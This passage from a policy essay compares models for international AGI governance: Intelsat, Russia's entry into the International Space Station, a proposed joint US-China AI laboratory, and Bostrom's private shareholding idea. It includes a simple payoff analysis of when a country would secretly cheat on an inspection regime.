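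Intelsat could wait 13 years for China to join and 27 for the Soviet Union, because a small rival network did it little harm. An AGI project could not wait that long, because a competitor with a tenth of its resources might still lose control of a dangerous model, or come close enough to catching up that everyone hurries.

### Russia and the space station

Russia joined the International Space Station much faster than the Soviet Union joined Intelsat. The United States had been planning a station with Europe, Canada and Japan since the 1980s. In 1993 these partners invited Russia, which knew more than anyone about long stays in orbit but could hardly pay its engineers. American officials feared that those engineers would sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Russia agreed to follow international limits on missile exports, and NASA paid it about $400 million for early joint flights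 and related work. Russia and the other partners signed the station's current agreement in 1998, and the first crew moved in two years later.

The United States and Russia came to depend on each other to run the International Space Station. The station relies heavily on its Russian section to stay in orbit, and its American section supplies most of the electricity. From the space shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets. This dependence helps explain why the partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It also protects the agreement better than a share certificate would, because a partner that broke the agreement would damage something it needed.

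But Russia joined the International Space Station after the space race was over, when it was poor and its relations with Washington were unusually good. The station was no threat to anyone, and each partner kept ownership of the parts it supplied. China today has far more bargaining power than Russia had in 1993, and AGI would matter far more to its security than the station did to Russia's.

China, by contrast, was kept out of the International Space Station. Chinese officials had expressed interest in taking part, but in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. In 2021 China launched the first section of its own station. China had been planning one since 1992, so exclusion was not the original reason, but exclusion removed any chance that China would settle for a share of the existing station.

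### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, would start with the United States and China. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they suggest a laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, with the two countries sharing control and profits equally. In a second article for the law and national security website Lawfare, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they imagine merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek".

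Their argument depends on software being easy to copy. If the United States builds a better model and gives China a copy, China catches up and the United States still has the model. Neither country then has reason to fear that the other's AI will defeat it. But neither could trust a simple promise to share, because the other might hand over an inferior model and keep its best one secret.

Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world. As long as it is, each country knows that no one, including its rival, has better AI than it does. If the laboratory fell behind a private company or a government project, the owner of the better model would gain an advantage and the race would resume. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory and recruit the best researchers. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American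 version and a Chinese one. The countries would also divide the computing power for running AI about equally, since a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies would still dominate the other.

Secret national work is the greatest danger to this plan, and sharing could make it worse. A secret team could start with the joint laboratory's latest model and methods, add a few improvements of its own, and have the best AI in the world. Researchers might also keep their most promising ideas for their own governments.

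Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful models will probably need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would only have to look for models better than the joint one, rather than examine every project in both countries. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though they concede that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

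The reply is weaker if AI does most AI research. Each country would legitimately have half the computing power for running models, and could use some of it to run thousands of AI systems as researchers on a secret project. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

The RAND model's payoffs give a rough idea of how good the inspections would have to be. Each country could expect 60 if both held back, 60 − c if both raced, and 100 − c if it raced and won, where c is the cost of the extra risk. Suppose a secret project has a probability q of winning undetected, and that otherwise its rival finds out and both countries race. Cheating then pays if

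q(100 − c) + (1 − q)(60 − c) > 60, which simplifies to q > c/40.

If c is 10, a country would cheat if it had more than a 25% chance of getting away with it. If c is 30, it would cheat only if that chance were above 75%. Governments that take the danger seriously could manage with fairly poor inspections, while those that don't would need very good ones.

Staying at the frontier also conflicts with being careful. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to manage the risk of losing control of AI more responsibly, because neither country would fear falling behind the other. But if a private company were three months behind, the laboratory could not pause for six months without losing the lead on which the arrangement depends. It would need something like MacAskill's ban on training outside the project, which both governments would have to enforce on their own companies.

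### Compared with private shares

The table compares the two joint projects with Bostrom's model. The judgements about timing and China are rough.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Joint US-China laboratory | Private shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | The United States, with other founders' consent for major decisions | Both governments equally | The company and its host government |
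| What China could see | Little unless it joined | The best shared models and methods | What the company publishes |
| Time to set up | Probably years | Probably years | Partly in place already |
| Chance that China takes part | Low on the present terms | Low now, but with the best terms | Fair if the United States allowed it, but China would probably keep its own project |
| Must China stop racing? | Yes, to keep the benefits | Yes, in practice | No |

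A joint project under equal control could be very careful or reckless about safety, depending on what happens when its members disagree. If the United States and China both had to approve each larger training run, a dispute would stop the work and the more cautious country would set the pace, whereas if both had to approve a pause, a dispute would let the work continue. With private shareholding, the host government can halt the company without asking anyone, which is quicker but leaves other countries dependent on its judgement.

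The designs also differ in what they would hide from China. MacAskill wants very strong security to keep outsiders from stealing the models, but this would also keep China from knowing what the project was doing. The joint laboratory would show China almost everything, but it would still have to keep its models from terrorists and other governments. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries could prevent espionage. Private companies also face espionage on a smaller scale, though they can choose their staff more freely.

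Private shareholding is clearly faster to arrange. As Bostrom points out, it needs no new treaty and little government money, since investors already pay for the companies' work. Intelsat took only two years to set up, but the Americans chose a small group of allies because they expected wider talks to be slow. The permanent agreements took another four years from the start of negotiations. A government that expected AGI within two years could not count on either joint project being ready. As Bostrom suggests, it could widen share ownership first and negotiate a treaty later, but the longer it waited, the more the leading country would have to give up.

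Bostrom concedes that China might close its own projects in favour of one that governments ran together, even if it would never do so for an American company. An official partnership could seem more dignified, and the profits would not pass through the American tax system first. But he thinks it unlikely that both countries would be willing to do this, and that if they were, China might accept an American company too. That last claim seems optimistic, since China would have a veto and a copy of the model as an equal partner in a joint laboratory, but might have neither as a shareholder in a company.

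Even so, the joint laboratory would need inspectors who could tell whether either country was secretly training a better model. With such inspectors, the two governments could instead enforce a limit on how fast their separate projects advance, without merging their best companies or agreeing on who should run them. They would lose some of the reassurance of having the same model, but would avoid teaching each other how to build a better one.
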